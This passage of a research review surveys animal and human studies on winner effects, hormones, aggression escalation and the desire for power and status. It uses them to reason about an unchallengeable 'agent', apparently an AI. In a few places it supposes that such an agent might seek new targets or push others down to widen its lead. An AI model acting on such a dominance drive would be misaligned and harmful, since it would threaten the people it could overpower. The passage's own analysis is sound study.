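- Two months before the final test, pairs of similar size fought, which sorted the fish into stronger and weaker competitors.
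- One month before, half of each group, chosen at random, met a much smaller fish that habitually lost, and so won. The other half met a larger habitual winner and lost. Most of these contests took less than a minute.
- One day before, Lan and Hsu matched the fish into pairs with the same history and gave one member of each pair another arranged win or loss. The other member had no contest.

The two members of each pair then fought, for a total of 480 contests. Pairs that had both won a month earlier displayed and attacked sooner than pairs that had both lost. A win the day before made fish that had lost a month earlier more likely to display first, attack first and win contests that ended without a real fight. For fish that had won a month earlier, another win had no detectable effect on any of the three. A second victory therefore seemed to add little to the first, whereas a ratchet with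 a fixed gain would have added the same amount again.

Other studies fall between these extremes, and the durations depend on what the researchers compared.

| Animal | What researchers compared | How long a difference lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pumpkinseed sunfish | Past winners against inexperienced opponents | 15 to 60 minutes |
| Stickleback | Past winners against inexperienced opponents | Under 3 hours |
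| Mangrove killifish, earlier experiment | Past winners or losers against inexperienced opponents | Gone within 4 days |
| Mosquitofish | Winners with losers, on willingness to pass a larger rival | No detectable decline after a week |
| Mangrove killifish, Lan and Hsu | Pairs of winners with pairs of losers, on speed to display and attack | Still present after a month |

The two longest durations come from comparisons of winners with losers, so the lasting difference could come from the defeat. In sticklebacks, the effect of a win had gone by six hours, while the effect of a loss only began to fade after that. Lan and Hsu regard their comparison as more sensitive than a fight against an inexperienced opponent, and it probably is, but it can't show that the victory still mattered after a month. For an agent that never loses, only the effect of victories counts, and most of the evidence shows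 that effect lasting hours.

How long the effect seems to last also depends on which behaviour is measured. In Lan and Hsu's experiment, the result of a fight a month earlier affected how soon the fish began to display and attack, but not how long they kept fighting once a real fight started. Only the ability they had shown two months earlier predicted the length of those fights. An experiment that counts only the outcomes of hard fights could therefore miss a lasting effect on how fights begin. Earlier fights that the researcher may not know about can also obscure the effect. Lan and Hsu avoided this problem by using fish that had never fought.

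Many experiments are also too small to follow a fading effect. Yan and colleagues pooled 168 results from arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, insects, mammals and reptiles and estimated that past winners win about two-thirds of their later fights. If a researcher stages 20 second fights, past winners must win at least 15 to show an effect by the usual 5% test. If their true chance of winning is two-thirds, that happens about 30% of the time. Once the effect has half worn off, it happens about 10% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researcher would need roughly 70 fights at full strength and 280 at half strength. If researchers report that the effect "disappeared" after an hour, it may only have become too small for their experiment to detect.

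The effect may also be absent in some species. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* reports almost no sign that winning or losing his first contest affected whether a male won his second. His size relative to his opponent decided the first contest.

### How a brief rise could leave a lasting change

The hormonal changes that follow a win come too late to help in that contest. The biologists Temitayo Oyegbile and Catherine Marler proposed that a temporary rise in androgens (the group of hormones that includes testosterone) after a win raises the chance of winning later contests. In support, *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* cites an experiment on cichlids, a family of freshwater fish, in which past winners won about 90% of their next fights. When researchers blocked the action of androgens, the winners' success fell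 to chance.

Marler's group has worked mostly on the California mouse, a monogamous species in which both sexes defend territory. Males have brief pulses of testosterone after encounters with other males. They show a winner effect after winning in their home cage, but not after winning in an unfamiliar one. In 2010, Matthew Fuxjager, Marler and colleagues reported in *Winning territorial disputes selectively enhances androgen sensitivity in neural pathways related to motivation and social aggression* that repeated wins also changed the brain. Winners had more androgen receptors, the proteins through which testosterone acts on cells, in a region that controls social aggression. Mice that had won at home also had more of these receptors in two regions involved in motivation and reward.

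More receptors would make the same pulse of testosterone act more strongly the next time. The pulse can end within hours while the animal stays more sensitive to the next one, so we can't judge how long a victory matters by how quickly testosterone returns to baseline. The location of the extra receptors is also the best physiological evidence that winning might change how much an animal wants to fight, not only how well it fights. This evidence is indirect, though, because the regions where they appear respond to many kinds of reward.

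A victory could also have a lasting effect through learning. Petric, Kalcounis-Rueppell and colleagues (2022), in *Testosterone pulses paired with a location induce a place preference*, gave wild California mice testosterone pulses at a particular place, which changed where the mice preferred to be. A pulse could similarly reinforce whatever the animal was doing at the time, including fighting. But *Are testosterone pulses a physiological mechanism for expanding activity beyond territories?* notes that males also have these pulses after meeting females, so the pulses aren't specific to victories.

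A lasting effect doesn't require a hormonal rise, though that is the usual explanation. Killifish are the only species in the table whose behaviour still differed after a month. *Sexual phenotype drives variation in endocrine responses to social challenge* reports that winning and losing change the later behaviour of hermaphrodite killifish without changing their androgen levels. Contests did raise an androgen in the rare males.

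### Fights that nobody wins

The biologist John Wingfield and his colleagues explained rises in testosterone differently. Their challenge hypothesis, published in 1990 to explain hormone levels in birds, holds that testosterone rises when males compete with one another and falls again when the competition ends. In Mazur's account, the change depends on who wins. If Wingfield's account is right, an agent that nobody dares to fight will have no such rises, but if Mazur's is right, easy wins might still raise its testosterone.

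Mirrors let researchers separate the effects of fighting from the effects of winning or losing. Male tilapia, which are cichlids, attack their own reflection because they don't recognize it. *Fighting Assessment Triggers Rapid Changes in Activity of the Brain* explains that the reflection copies the fish's behaviour, so the fish fights hard but gets no sign that it has won or lost. *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* concludes that androgen levels respond to the outcome an animal perceives, not to fighting alone.

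Other researchers have questioned whether mirror fights are a fair test. *Chemical diplomacy in male tilapia* describes an experiment on another cichlid in which males had similar hormone levels after fighting a mirror and after fighting a real opponent, though their brains responded differently. Critics replied that these hormone levels were unusually low for cichlids and were measured in blood, while other work used urine or droppings. On balance the evidence favours Mazur's view that the outcome matters, but the no-winner result comes from fish that were fighting their own reflections.

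*Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition* found no overall difference in people's testosterone between winners and losers or between clear and narrow results. The margin mattered only among participants who began with high cortisol, a stress hormone. Their testosterone fell by about 9% after a narrow win and hardly changed after a clear one. Because this appeared in only half of the sample, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, an agent that wins every contest easily would avoid the drop in testosterone that follows a narrow win, but would not get a rise either.

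### Victories by chance

Experiments with people can randomize victory without involving hormones. In *Winner and loser effects in humans*, Smith and Dukas (2024) randomly assigned students to win or lose a first task. Winners outperformed losers on the second task by 0.25 standard deviations in a shooting game and 0.16 in a reading test. The 219 players of the game believed that their computer opponents were other students, while the 166 readers were told after their first test that they had scored in the top or bottom tenth. The reading result only just reached statistical significance. The second round of the game directly followed the first, so the game provides no evidence of how quickly the effect fades.

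Descamps, Ke and Page, in *How success breeds success*, went further and asked why a win helps. Pairs of students of similar ability competed for a prize over up to three ten-minute rounds, and whoever won two rounds took it. Their task was to type blocks of 20 characters backwards. The number of blocks determined only a student's chance of winning the round:

chance of winning = own blocks / (own blocks + opponent's blocks)

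Among students with the same chance of winning, luck decided who won. In the second round, first-round winners completed about 4.5 more blocks than comparable losers; the average was about 20.

One explanation is strategic. The winner of the first round needs only one more win to get the prize, while the loser needs two and must make the effort for both, so the winner has a stronger incentive to try. Descamps and colleagues removed this incentive in one version by letting a simulated die decide the third round, and winners still completed 2.9 more blocks. In another version the die decided the first round, so the strategic incentive remained but the win was no evidence of the student's ability. The difference shrank to 0.3 blocks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

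The effect seems to come from what a win tells people about themselves. In the first two versions, winning raised students' estimate of their chance in the next round by 19 and 15 percentage points. Descamps and colleagues then told both students exactly how each had performed, so that the result added no information. The estimate rose by 7 points and the advantage fell to 1.5 blocks, and neither was statistically significant. This supports the self-assessment model, but each version had only about 50 participants, and the 1.5 blocks were not clearly smaller than the 2.9. The researchers warn that they haven't shown the effect to be absent.

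### Winning again and wanting another contest

The review *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) distinguishes a narrow meaning of "winner effect", in which past winners are more likely to win, from a looser one, in which they behave more aggressively. Neither effect necessarily means that the winner wants another contest.

Kozlowski and colleagues found that the longer they waited after a crayfish's victory, the less likely it was to win its next fight, but the more likely it was to start one. The drive for dominance would therefore seem to fade within the hour if measured by wins, but to grow if measured by fights started. The growth may only be recovery from the first fight. They reported the result only briefly, at a conference, but it shows that how fast a winner's advantage fades can't be used to measure how fast its drive fades.

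Willingness to face a rival can last longer than the ability to beat one. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates*, male mosquitofish that had won a contest were more likely than losers to leave a safe area when a larger male stood between them and some females. This difference did not detectably decline over a week. Winners and losers behaved alike when the way was clear or blocked only by a juvenile. But the males were trying to reach females, so the experiment measured the risk they would accept for a mate rather than a desire to beat rivals.

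Descamps and colleagues came closest to measuring, in money, how willing people are to keep competing. Their students could stop working at any moment and keep what was left of a small payment, which shrank by half a cent for every second they worked. In the basic contest, first-round winners worked about two minutes longer in the second round than comparable losers. In the version that removed the winners' strategic reason to work longer, they worked about half a minute longer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the students were in any case competing for a prize.

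*Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge*, a study of wild geladas (a monkey of the Ethiopian highlands), repeats the claim that the rise in androgens after a win encourages males to enter further dominance contests. A direct test would offer a past winner a contest with nothing to gain except the victory, and measure how much it would give up to enter an hour, a day and a month after its earlier win. The rate at which that amount fell would give the decay for the accumulation formula.

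## What happens to animals that keep winning?

Most of the evidence on how long the effects of winning last comes from animals that had won only once or twice. Natalia Kudryavtseva and her colleagues in Novosibirsk arranged for male mice to win fights every day for about three weeks, making them close to an agent that never loses. The winners became more aggressive, and two weeks without a fight made them even more aggressive.

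### Three weeks of victories

Smagin, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice*, describe the procedure. Two males of equal weight live in a cage divided by a clear, perforated partition that lets them see, hear and smell each other. Every afternoon the experimenters remove the partition for ten minutes, or until a severe attack has lasted three minutes. Within two or three meetings one male is dominant, and he chases and bites while the other only defends himself. The pair stays together for three days. After that the winner stays in his cage, and the experimenters move the loser to a different winner's cage each day, so every winner fights a new opponent daily who has already lost to another male.

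Smagin and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that winners made in this way will attack much heavier males, females, juveniles and rivals that are plainly submitting. In three of the four strains they tested for anxiety or aggression, winners also avoided exposed parts of a maze or showed other signs of being more anxious than mice that hadn't fought. But the fights decided which mice became winners, so a winner may have been unusual before his first fight. Comparing each winner with himself avoids this problem, and the researchers did that with eight winners that had fought for 21 days. For the next 14 days, each lived beside a defeated male he could not reach. One day before the final test, the researchers replaced this neighbour with an unfamiliar defeated male.

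| Average in a ten-minute test | Before the break | After two weeks without fights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the first attack | 113 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Total time attacking | 27 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Length of one attack | 3.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Number of attacks | 6.5 | 9.8 (not a significant change) |

The first two changes barely reached statistical significance. The experiment also had no group that kept fighting during the same two weeks, so it can't show whether the break raised aggression more than further victories would have.

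Other experiments from the same line of research also found that winning mice became more aggressive after a break from fighting. In *Modeling fighting deprivation effect in mouse repeated aggression paradigm* (2011), this happened to mice that had won 20 daily encounters in a row. Other pleasures during the break (access to females or sweet water) seemed to make little difference. *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens* (Kudryavtseva, Smagin and colleagues, 2025) compared winners after 20 days of fights with winners that had then gone 14 days without any. The second group spent more time at the partition before a fight, which the researchers use to measure motivation to attack, and more time in hostile behaviour once the partition was removed. The study used only the most aggressive winners, so the result may not hold for the rest.

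These mice became readier to attack during two weeks without a win, much as hunger grows between meals. Two of the models of a dominance drive have trouble explaining this, because a drive that decays should have weakened and a ratchet should have stayed where it was. The moving setpoint that Keramati and colleagues proposed for cocaine can produce the rise if the raised target falls more slowly than the effect of the last dose. The gap between what the animal has and what it has come to need is then widest some time after the supply stops.

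Kudryavtseva and colleagues similarly interpret the rise as withdrawal from something rewarding. Part of their evidence comes from drugs. Haloperidol, which blocks receptors for the signalling chemical dopamine, curbs aggression in mice with two days of fighting experience but not in mice with 20 days. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, also curbs aggression in mice with little experience but not in long-time winners given the same doses. These results suggest that long winning changes the brain's reward systems, but they don't show that the change makes the mouse want fights more. The genetic evidence is harder to interpret. After 20 days of winning, 2,629 genes in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, were more or less active than in mice without that experience. After the break, the number was 1,111. Much of the gene activity in this region was therefore returning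 to normal while aggression was rising. The researchers attribute the aggression to genes that stayed abnormal, but they assumed this in their analysis and the experiment didn't test it.

### Working for the chance to attack

A mouse that works to get an opponent gives better evidence of wanting a fight than one that is given an opponent, as Kudryavtseva's mice were. Golden, Heins and colleagues (2017) used methods from research on drug addiction to measure this in *Compulsive addiction-like aggressive behavior in mice*. They trained older males of the CD-1 strain to press a lever for the chance to attack a younger male of a smaller strain. The mice learned to do it, and they went back to seeking attacks after enforced abstinence and after the researchers had suppressed the habit by punishing it.

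In a larger group, Golden and colleagues also offered the mice a different reward in place of an attack, and raised the number of presses required for each opportunity to attack to test how hard they would work. About 19% of the mice attacked intensely, were less likely to choose the other reward, worked harder, relapsed more readily, and kept attacking despite punishment. The rest also pressed for attacks, but they were easier to discourage or distract.

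The share of compulsive mice in the strain is probably lower than 19%. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* notes that studies of this kind often test males beforehand and drop the 20–30% that don't attack. If Golden's mice were screened this way, the compulsive mice would be about 14% of all males. The same paper found that male CD1 mice will press a lever just to interact through a mesh with another male of the same age and size. Some of the pressing in the attack studies may therefore be for social contact, though that doesn't easily explain why a mouse would keep attacking when punished.

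Practice may also increase the drive to attack. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, 35 males that had already proved aggressive pressed the lever sooner and more often over seven days, and they also attacked more often. Part of that increase must come from the mice learning what the lever does. But the males in *Arc-Expressing Accessory Olfactory Bulb Interneurons Support Chemosensory Social Behavioral Plasticity* had no lever. They were given an intruder for ten minutes a day over eight days, and they too attacked sooner and more often towards the end.

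There is a plausible mechanism for this. Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression* reports that victories strengthen aggression circuits in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that researchers had thought was responsible for instinct, not learning. In work described by The Transmitter, switching off a connection between the hypothalamus and the amygdala blocked the changes at nerve junctions that otherwise followed winning. Such changes often last only hours or a day, so an increase in aggression over weeks would need longer-lasting ones.

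Escalation can also mean that a mouse attacks a wider range of targets, without attacking any one of them more. Mutovina, Sapronova and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged Aggressive Experience Accelerates Resolution of Inflammation in Blood and Microglia*, gave 46 CD1 males a daily confrontation with a weaker male for 30 days. They also tested whether each one would attack an anaesthetized male, which can neither threaten nor submit. The mice fell into three groups:

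- 24% attacked an active partner less as the weeks passed, and left the anaesthetized one alone. They still attacked in at least half of their daily encounters.
- 40% attacked an active partner strongly throughout but left the anaesthetized one alone.
- 36% attacked both, and their attacks on the anaesthetized male grew longer over the month.

Attacks on an ordinary partner did not increase significantly in either of the two more aggressive groups. The third group had been the most aggressive towards the anaesthetized male in the first test, before the month of victories, so winning seems to have exaggerated a difference that already existed. About ten days after the last confrontation, these mice still attacked an immobile male for longer than they had at the start. The boundaries between the three groups may be less sharp than the percentages suggest, because the researchers used a statistical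 procedure to sort the mice by behaviour and found no difference between the groups in the activity of the brain genes they measured.

### Attack that runs down

In other experiments, fighting declined with repetition. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael Potegal studied attack in female golden hamsters, which readily fight intruders. Just after a brief attack on one intruder, a hamster was quicker to attack the next. This effect, which Potegal called priming, wore off within the same day. But if the hamster could keep attacking, her attacks eventually declined, which he called satiation.

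An animal can get its fill of fighting in each session and still become more aggressive over weeks, just as a person who overeats for months still gets full at each dinner. But Kudryavtseva's mice fought for at most ten minutes, and the experimenters cut the fiercest fights short after about three, so the mice that most wanted to attack may not have had enough each day.

Fighting also declines when the rival stays the same. Many territorial songbirds respond strongly to a recording of a stranger's song but only weakly to that of an established neighbour. Biologists call this the "dear enemy" effect, and habituation explains part of it. But if an experimenter plays the neighbour's song from the wrong side of the territory, the owner may react as strongly as he would to a stranger. He is still as aggressive as before, but he responds less to a particular bird in the place where it belongs.

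The same thing happens inside groups. When unfamiliar hens or mice first live together they fight a lot, and the fighting drops once each animal has learned whom it can beat. The dominant animal may still care about its rank, though. The University of Kentucky's material on aggression in laboratory mice describes a dominant mouse mounting a subordinate, which responds with a submissive posture. These exchanges can take up as much as 15% of a mouse's daily activity. They settle who is dominant without a fight, but a serious fight starts if the subordinate responds with aggression. A settled hierarchy may therefore give the dominant mouse frequent small victories, which would satisfy its drive for dominance and also make that drive look weak.

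A longer run of victories also doesn't always have a larger effect. Harrison, Vega-Trejo and Jennions (2021), in *The effect of brief or prolonged bouts of winning or losing*, tested this with mosquitofish, a small freshwater species whose males fight over females. They paired males of similar size and randomly assigned one of each pair to live with smaller rivals, which he beat, and the other to live with larger ones, which beat him. This lasted a day, a week or three weeks, with a new rival about every three days. The two males then competed directly for a female for 20 minutes.

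Across 106 pairs, winners made more attempts to mate than losers, succeeded more often and spent more time near the female, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in aggression towards the other male. If every victory had added to the effect, the gap between winners and losers should have been largest after three weeks. Harrison and colleagues found no significant sign of that on any of these four measures. Aggression increased with the length of the treatment in winners and losers alike, so weeks of fighting seem to have affected it more than the results of the fights.

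Harrison and colleagues suggest that males may not keep count of their wins, or that the effect of a win fades so quickly that only the latest one matters. Either would count against the idea that the drive for dominance builds with each win. But the study had only 32 to 38 pairs for each duration, too few to rule out a modest increase, and the researchers counted behaviour around a female and didn't measure how much the fish wanted to fight. An advantage over the mouse experiments is that chance decided who won.

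The winner's size may also influence the effect of a victory. In Harrison and colleagues' study, small winners tended to spend more time near the female than large winners did, particularly after the longer treatments. That fits Perkes and Laskowski's self-assessment model, since a large male already wins most of his fights and learns little from another victory. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the pattern appeared on only one of the four measures.

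### Testosterone when nobody contests the rank

Wingfield's challenge hypothesis, which links rises in testosterone to competition, also suggests why an animal might calm down once its position is safe. Birds that breed seasonally can breed at the testosterone level they reach in spring, and staying at the higher level that contests produce has drawbacks. In several species, males given extra testosterone feed their chicks less. On this account, a secure male's testosterone is low because he doesn't need more for contests.

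*Effects of repeated aggressive encounters on approach to a female* found that winning every day for ten days left the testosterone of male mice unchanged. Wingfield's account could explain this, since an opponent that has already given up is hardly a challenge. But mice in similar experiments do become more aggressive, which suggests that winning can increase aggression without a lasting rise in testosterone. The comparison is loose, because those mice were of a different strain and had only half as many days of victories. The ten-day winners also responded less than other males to a receptive female behind a partition, both in behaviour and in hormones, so repeated fighting had apparently not increased their motivation in general.

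Wild baboons hold rank for months or years. Robert Sapolsky, who began studying olive baboons in Kenya in the late 1970s, anaesthetized males with darts and took blood samples. While the hierarchy was stable, high-ranking males had low resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and no more testosterone than other males. When the hierarchy broke down and males were fighting over rank, the high-ranking males no longer had lower cortisol, and they had more testosterone than the others. This is close to what the challenge hypothesis predicts.

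Laurence Gesquiere and her colleagues reported a different result in 2011. They had followed 125 male yellow baboons for nine years at Amboseli, also in Kenya, and measured hormones in their droppings. High-ranking males had more testosterone and lower levels of stress hormones than low-ranking males, whether the hierarchy was stable or not. The alpha male, who holds the top rank, also had high testosterone, but his stress hormones were much higher than those of the male just below him.

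The two studies differ in species and method. Droppings reflect hormone levels over many hours, while a blood sample reflects a single moment. Gesquiere's study is the larger, and it counts against the idea that the top male's hormone levels fall when the hierarchy is stable. But ranks may stay the same because the alpha keeps defending his, and he also spends considerable effort guarding fertile females from other males. His hormone levels may therefore reflect a position that others still contest, in which case the result could be consistent with the challenge hypothesis.

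We can't learn from baboons what would happen to an agent that nobody could challenge, because every alpha eventually loses his rank to a younger or stronger male. High testosterone in an alpha is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect a growing wish to dominate, a constant one, or only the physical demands of the role.

### New opponents and old ones

The studies that found escalation and those that found fading contradict each other less than they seem to, because their winners mostly faced different kinds of opponents. Kudryavtseva's winners met a stranger every day. The calm neighbours and the dominant animals in settled groups lived among animals they knew, and in the groups those animals had already submitted.

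Smagin and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity in the escalating mice. They put either a familiar or an unfamiliar male behind the partition and recorded how long the winner spent close to it over five minutes. In all four strains, winners spent more time near the partition when the male was unfamiliar, even after three weeks of victories. A better experiment would give some winners the same beaten rival every day and others a new one, then compare them after a month. If only the second group escalated, the escalation would depend on meeting strangers, not on winning alone.

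Familiarity can't explain everything, though. Submission should calm a winner as familiarity does, but Mutovina's most aggressive mice kept attacking partners that submitted. In *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems*, some mice with 20 days of victories paused only for a short rest before attacking again, whatever the loser did. Others usually stopped when the loser went still or took up a submissive posture.

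An agent with no opponents left could be in either of two situations. Its former rivals might still be around and all submit to it. The evidence from settled groups suggests that it would then fight little but still require signs of submission, and might react violently if one failed to come. Alternatively, it might have nobody to dominate. The mice that went without fights come closest to this, and they became more ready to attack over two weeks. If an agent's drive worked the same way, its quiet behaviour after the last victory would be poor evidence that the drive had gone, since the drive would show only when a new target appeared or the agent found a way to make one.

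The breaks in these experiments lasted two weeks at most, and a drive that builds up for two weeks might still fade over a year. The mice also had a defeated male in view throughout, and his smell and movements may have sustained the drive in a way that an empty cage would not.

Much would also depend on which animal reached the top. Between a fifth and a third of CD-1 males became compulsive or indiscriminate attackers, depending on the test, while about a quarter of Mutovina's mice became calmer after the same run of victories. Strain also matters. In Smagin's experiment, 90–95% of the males in one strain fought during the three weeks, compared with about 70% in the others, and winners in that strain attacked for an average of 126 seconds out of ten minutes, compared with 26 to 39 seconds in the other three. Experimenters distribute victories evenly in studies like these. Where animals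 have to fight their way up, the ones that keep attacking after others would have stopped may be over-represented among those that never lose, so the typical mouse could be a poor guide to how undefeated animals usually behave.

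## Do people want less power once they have it?

Researchers can ask people how much power they want, give them some, and ask again. Psychologists who have done something close to this found that getting power can reduce the desire for it. The effect depends on whether the power frees people from others' control or gives them control over others.

### Control over others and freedom from them

A manager usually has both influence, meaning a say in what happens to employees, and autonomy, meaning that fewer people have a say in what happens to the manager. In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) tested whether people want power for the influence or the autonomy. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, the autonomy that people experienced predicted how much power they wanted, while the influence they experienced did not.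 Gaining autonomy satisfied the desire for power, but gaining influence did not. Lammers and colleagues conclude that people want power to control their own fate rather than to control others.

A correlation alone could mean that people with little interest in power choose independent work, so some of the studies prompted people to think about having more or less autonomy or influence. In two of them, 205 Americans and 181 Indians recruited online were randomly assigned to recall a time when they controlled other people, had no control over them, were free of others' control, or were under it. Another experiment asked people to imagine a promotion with no extra money. Most would turn it down, according to a *New York Magazine* summary quoted on the press page of C-SEB, a research centre in Cologne. Someone who enjoyed power over others for its own sake should have accepted, though people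 might also refuse because a bigger job is more work.

*Power and Choice* (Inesi, Botti and colleagues, 2011) proposes that power over others and choice in one's own life are substitutes, since both give people a sense of control. *We've Got to Have It Under Control*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two of the experiments. In one, people who had just thought about being powerless preferred a shop with fifteen versions of a product to one with three, and they would drive further or wait longer to reach it than people who had thought about having power. In the other, people who had been denied choice expressed a stronger wish for a powerful position than people who had been free to choose. People who lacked only power or only choice could be content with the other.

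These results are consistent with the idea that people seek a certain level of control over their own lives and want power less as they approach it. That control can come from the choice in a well-stocked shop as well as from a senior job. An agent that nobody could defeat would have as much control over its own life as possible, so if it wanted power only for that control, it would not want more.

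But people who want power for autonomy want it as a means to something else, so only the finding about influence bears on a dominance drive. Lammers and colleagues found no sign that having influence reduces the desire for power, as it would if the drive had a setpoint, or increases it, as it would if the drive worked like a ratchet. Perhaps most of their participants had a dominance drive too weak for influence to satisfy or strengthen.

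### Influence without freedom

Psychologists had widely assumed that control over others brings freedom for oneself. To test this, Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, had 298 students spend seven minutes recalling either one of the same four kinds of event or their last grocery trip. The students then rated how much influence and autonomy they had at the time. The researchers pooled these ratings with three earlier samples, including the American and Indian ones, for a total of 796 people.

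| Events that people recalled | Difference in autonomy, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Free of others' control, compared with under their control | +2.10 |
| Controlling others, compared with under their control | +1.41 |
| Controlling others, compared with having no control over them | +0.15 |
| Controlling others, compared with buying groceries | −0.09 |
| Controlling others, compared with free of their control | −0.70 |

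The differences of 0.15 and −0.09 are not statistically significant. People who recalled being in charge felt 1.62 standard deviations more influential than people who recalled having no control over others, but they felt about as free as people buying groceries. The estimates are rough. The 0.15 could be anything from −0.47 to 0.77, and results differed considerably between samples, so influence may bring some freedom in some settings.

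In another study, 266 students filled in questionnaires about how much they could get others to do and how much control they had over their own lives. The two were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.21), and the link was mostly stronger among students who reported little power. Leach and colleagues suggest that a certain amount of power over others can restore lost freedom, but that further increases also bring more responsibility and closer scrutiny. For example, modern companies expect managers to attend to their subordinates' wishes, and they evaluate the managers too.

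Leach and colleagues add that people may be too optimistic about what having power is like, and that this may feed their wish for it. Someone who wants freedom may expect the next promotion to supply it, be disappointed, and try for the one after that. This looks like a moving setpoint or a ratchet, but the amount of freedom the person wants has stayed the same. Leach and colleagues point out that the last of the nine studies in 2016 gave some indication that rank does bring autonomy at the very top, where nobody in the organization is left to evaluate or control the person in charge. If that is right, only the top position would satisfy such a person, and their drive for power would fade once they became unchallengeable.

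### Paying to decide for other people

Some people value influence even when it brings them no freedom. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) reports an online experiment with 1,800 people in Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant first made ten choices about how to pay two strangers, and received 2,000 points whatever she chose. One option always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one of them 3,000 points and the second an amount that the program adjusted each round until it found an unequal split the participant liked exactly as much as the equal one.

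The program then presented those two splits again, with two new strangers as recipients, and measured how much the participant would pay to choose between them herself rather than let someone else choose. She liked both splits equally, so she had no reason to care which one the strangers received. Because the choice was private and couldn't earn her admiration, and because it didn't affect her own freedom, she could only be paying for the act of deciding.

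Of the 1,514 people for whom the program found such a pair, 41.4% paid to keep the decision, giving up 8.2% of their endowment on average. 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% paid to avoid deciding, giving up 4.7% on average. Across all 1,514, people paid a net average of 2.5% of their endowment to decide. People who paid more to decide also viewed authoritarian rule more favourably and scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much someone approves of some groups ranking above others. Men and women didn't differ.

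That counts against the claim that people don't want to be masters of others, at least if the claim is meant to cover everyone. It needn't contradict the averages that Lammers and colleagues reported. If two-fifths of people like deciding for others, two-fifths don't care and a fifth dislike it, an experiment that compares group averages may find that influence hardly changes the desire for power, even though many participants enjoy influence.

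Gomez-Martinez and Herz measured a milder preference than a drive for dominance, because the recipients in their experiment were given money and did not have to obey or submit to anyone. They also offered the role only once. A version that let people hold the role for a week and asked for their price every day would distinguish between the models. The price should fall if deciding for others satisfies the desire, and rise if each decision strengthens it.

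### High status, or higher status than others

The evidence on status, meaning freely given respect, is different. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* cites evidence that people's well-being, self-esteem and health depend on how much respect they get, and that they monitor their standing closely and react strongly to threats to it. Whether success can satisfy this desire depends partly on whether people want to be highly respected or to be more respected than others. Everyone on a team could be highly respected, but they can't all outrank one another.

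*Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) tested whether people want high status in itself or higher status than others. The researchers put 226 students into groups of five, gave them invented personality scores for one another and had them rate each other's status. They then told each student, falsely, that the group had rated them 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others had averaged 4 or 6. Students who heard they had a 6 felt better than those who heard they had a 4, as measured by mood, life satisfaction and self-esteem. They also felt better when the others had a 4 rather than a 6. When everyone had the same status, whether it was 4 or 6 made no detectable difference.

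Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the students cared only about their standing relative to others, but the study was too small to establish that. The comparison between the two equal groups involved 113 students, so it could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The advantage of being the only one with a 6, rather than sharing it with everyone, also fell just short of statistical significance. However, the competitive pattern was not confined to men or narcissists.

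The second study asked 715 people online to choose between imaginary groups. In one version, they could have a status of 5 where others averaged 6, or a status of 4.5 where others averaged 4. Choosing the second group means giving up half a point of respect in order to be ahead. The researchers used seven such choices, each corresponding to a different value of an index of how much relative status matters:

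index = ln(own status in B / own status in A) / ln(others' status in B / others' status in A)

An index of 0 means a person cares only about their level of respect, and an index of 1 means they care only about how it compares with others'. A person who is indifferent between the two options above has an index of ln(4.5/5) / ln(4/6), or about 0.26, so anyone with a higher index prefers to be ahead at 4.5. People in the survey generally preferred to have higher status than others, even when this lowered everyone's status.

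Someone can still want more relative status after reaching first place if they care about the size of their lead as well as their rank. The index assumes that the size of the lead matters, because it measures the ratio of a person's status to others'. Someone with a 7, the highest possible score, in a group averaging 4 has a ratio of 1.75. If the others fell to 2, that ratio would double. An agent that wanted a bigger lead would have a reason to push others down long after none of them could threaten it. Anderson and Hildreth tested whether people like being ahead, but an agent that always wins raises a different question, which is whether people who are already far ahead want a still bigger lead.

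Success can also renew the wish for status by changing who someone's peers are. The review notes that money alone earns a rich person no respect from people who are just as rich. A banker who gets rich and moves to a street of other rich bankers loses the advantage the money brought, and may start striving again. This renewed striving is hard to tell apart from the effect of a moving setpoint, even though the banker's target is the same and only the neighbours have changed.

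### How much money would be enough

Money has no top rank, so it's a good test of whether people set their own limit. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Participants chose a lottery prize from a range of 10,000 to 100 billion US dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Most people don't actually want to be millionaires* (2022). The researchers explain in BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022) that they used a lottery so that people wouldn't think about the long hours, risks or crimes that a fortune might require. Without those deterrents, a limit in the answers points to a setpoint rather than a settling point.

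In 86% of the countries, most people said that $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries most people chose $1 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence.

Most people seem to have a limit, but it is very high. Ten million dollars invested at 4% would yield $400,000 a year, which few people ever earn. Someone with that limit could want more money all their life and behave almost exactly like someone with no limit. The two would behave differently only after an extraordinary run of success, which an agent that always wins would have.

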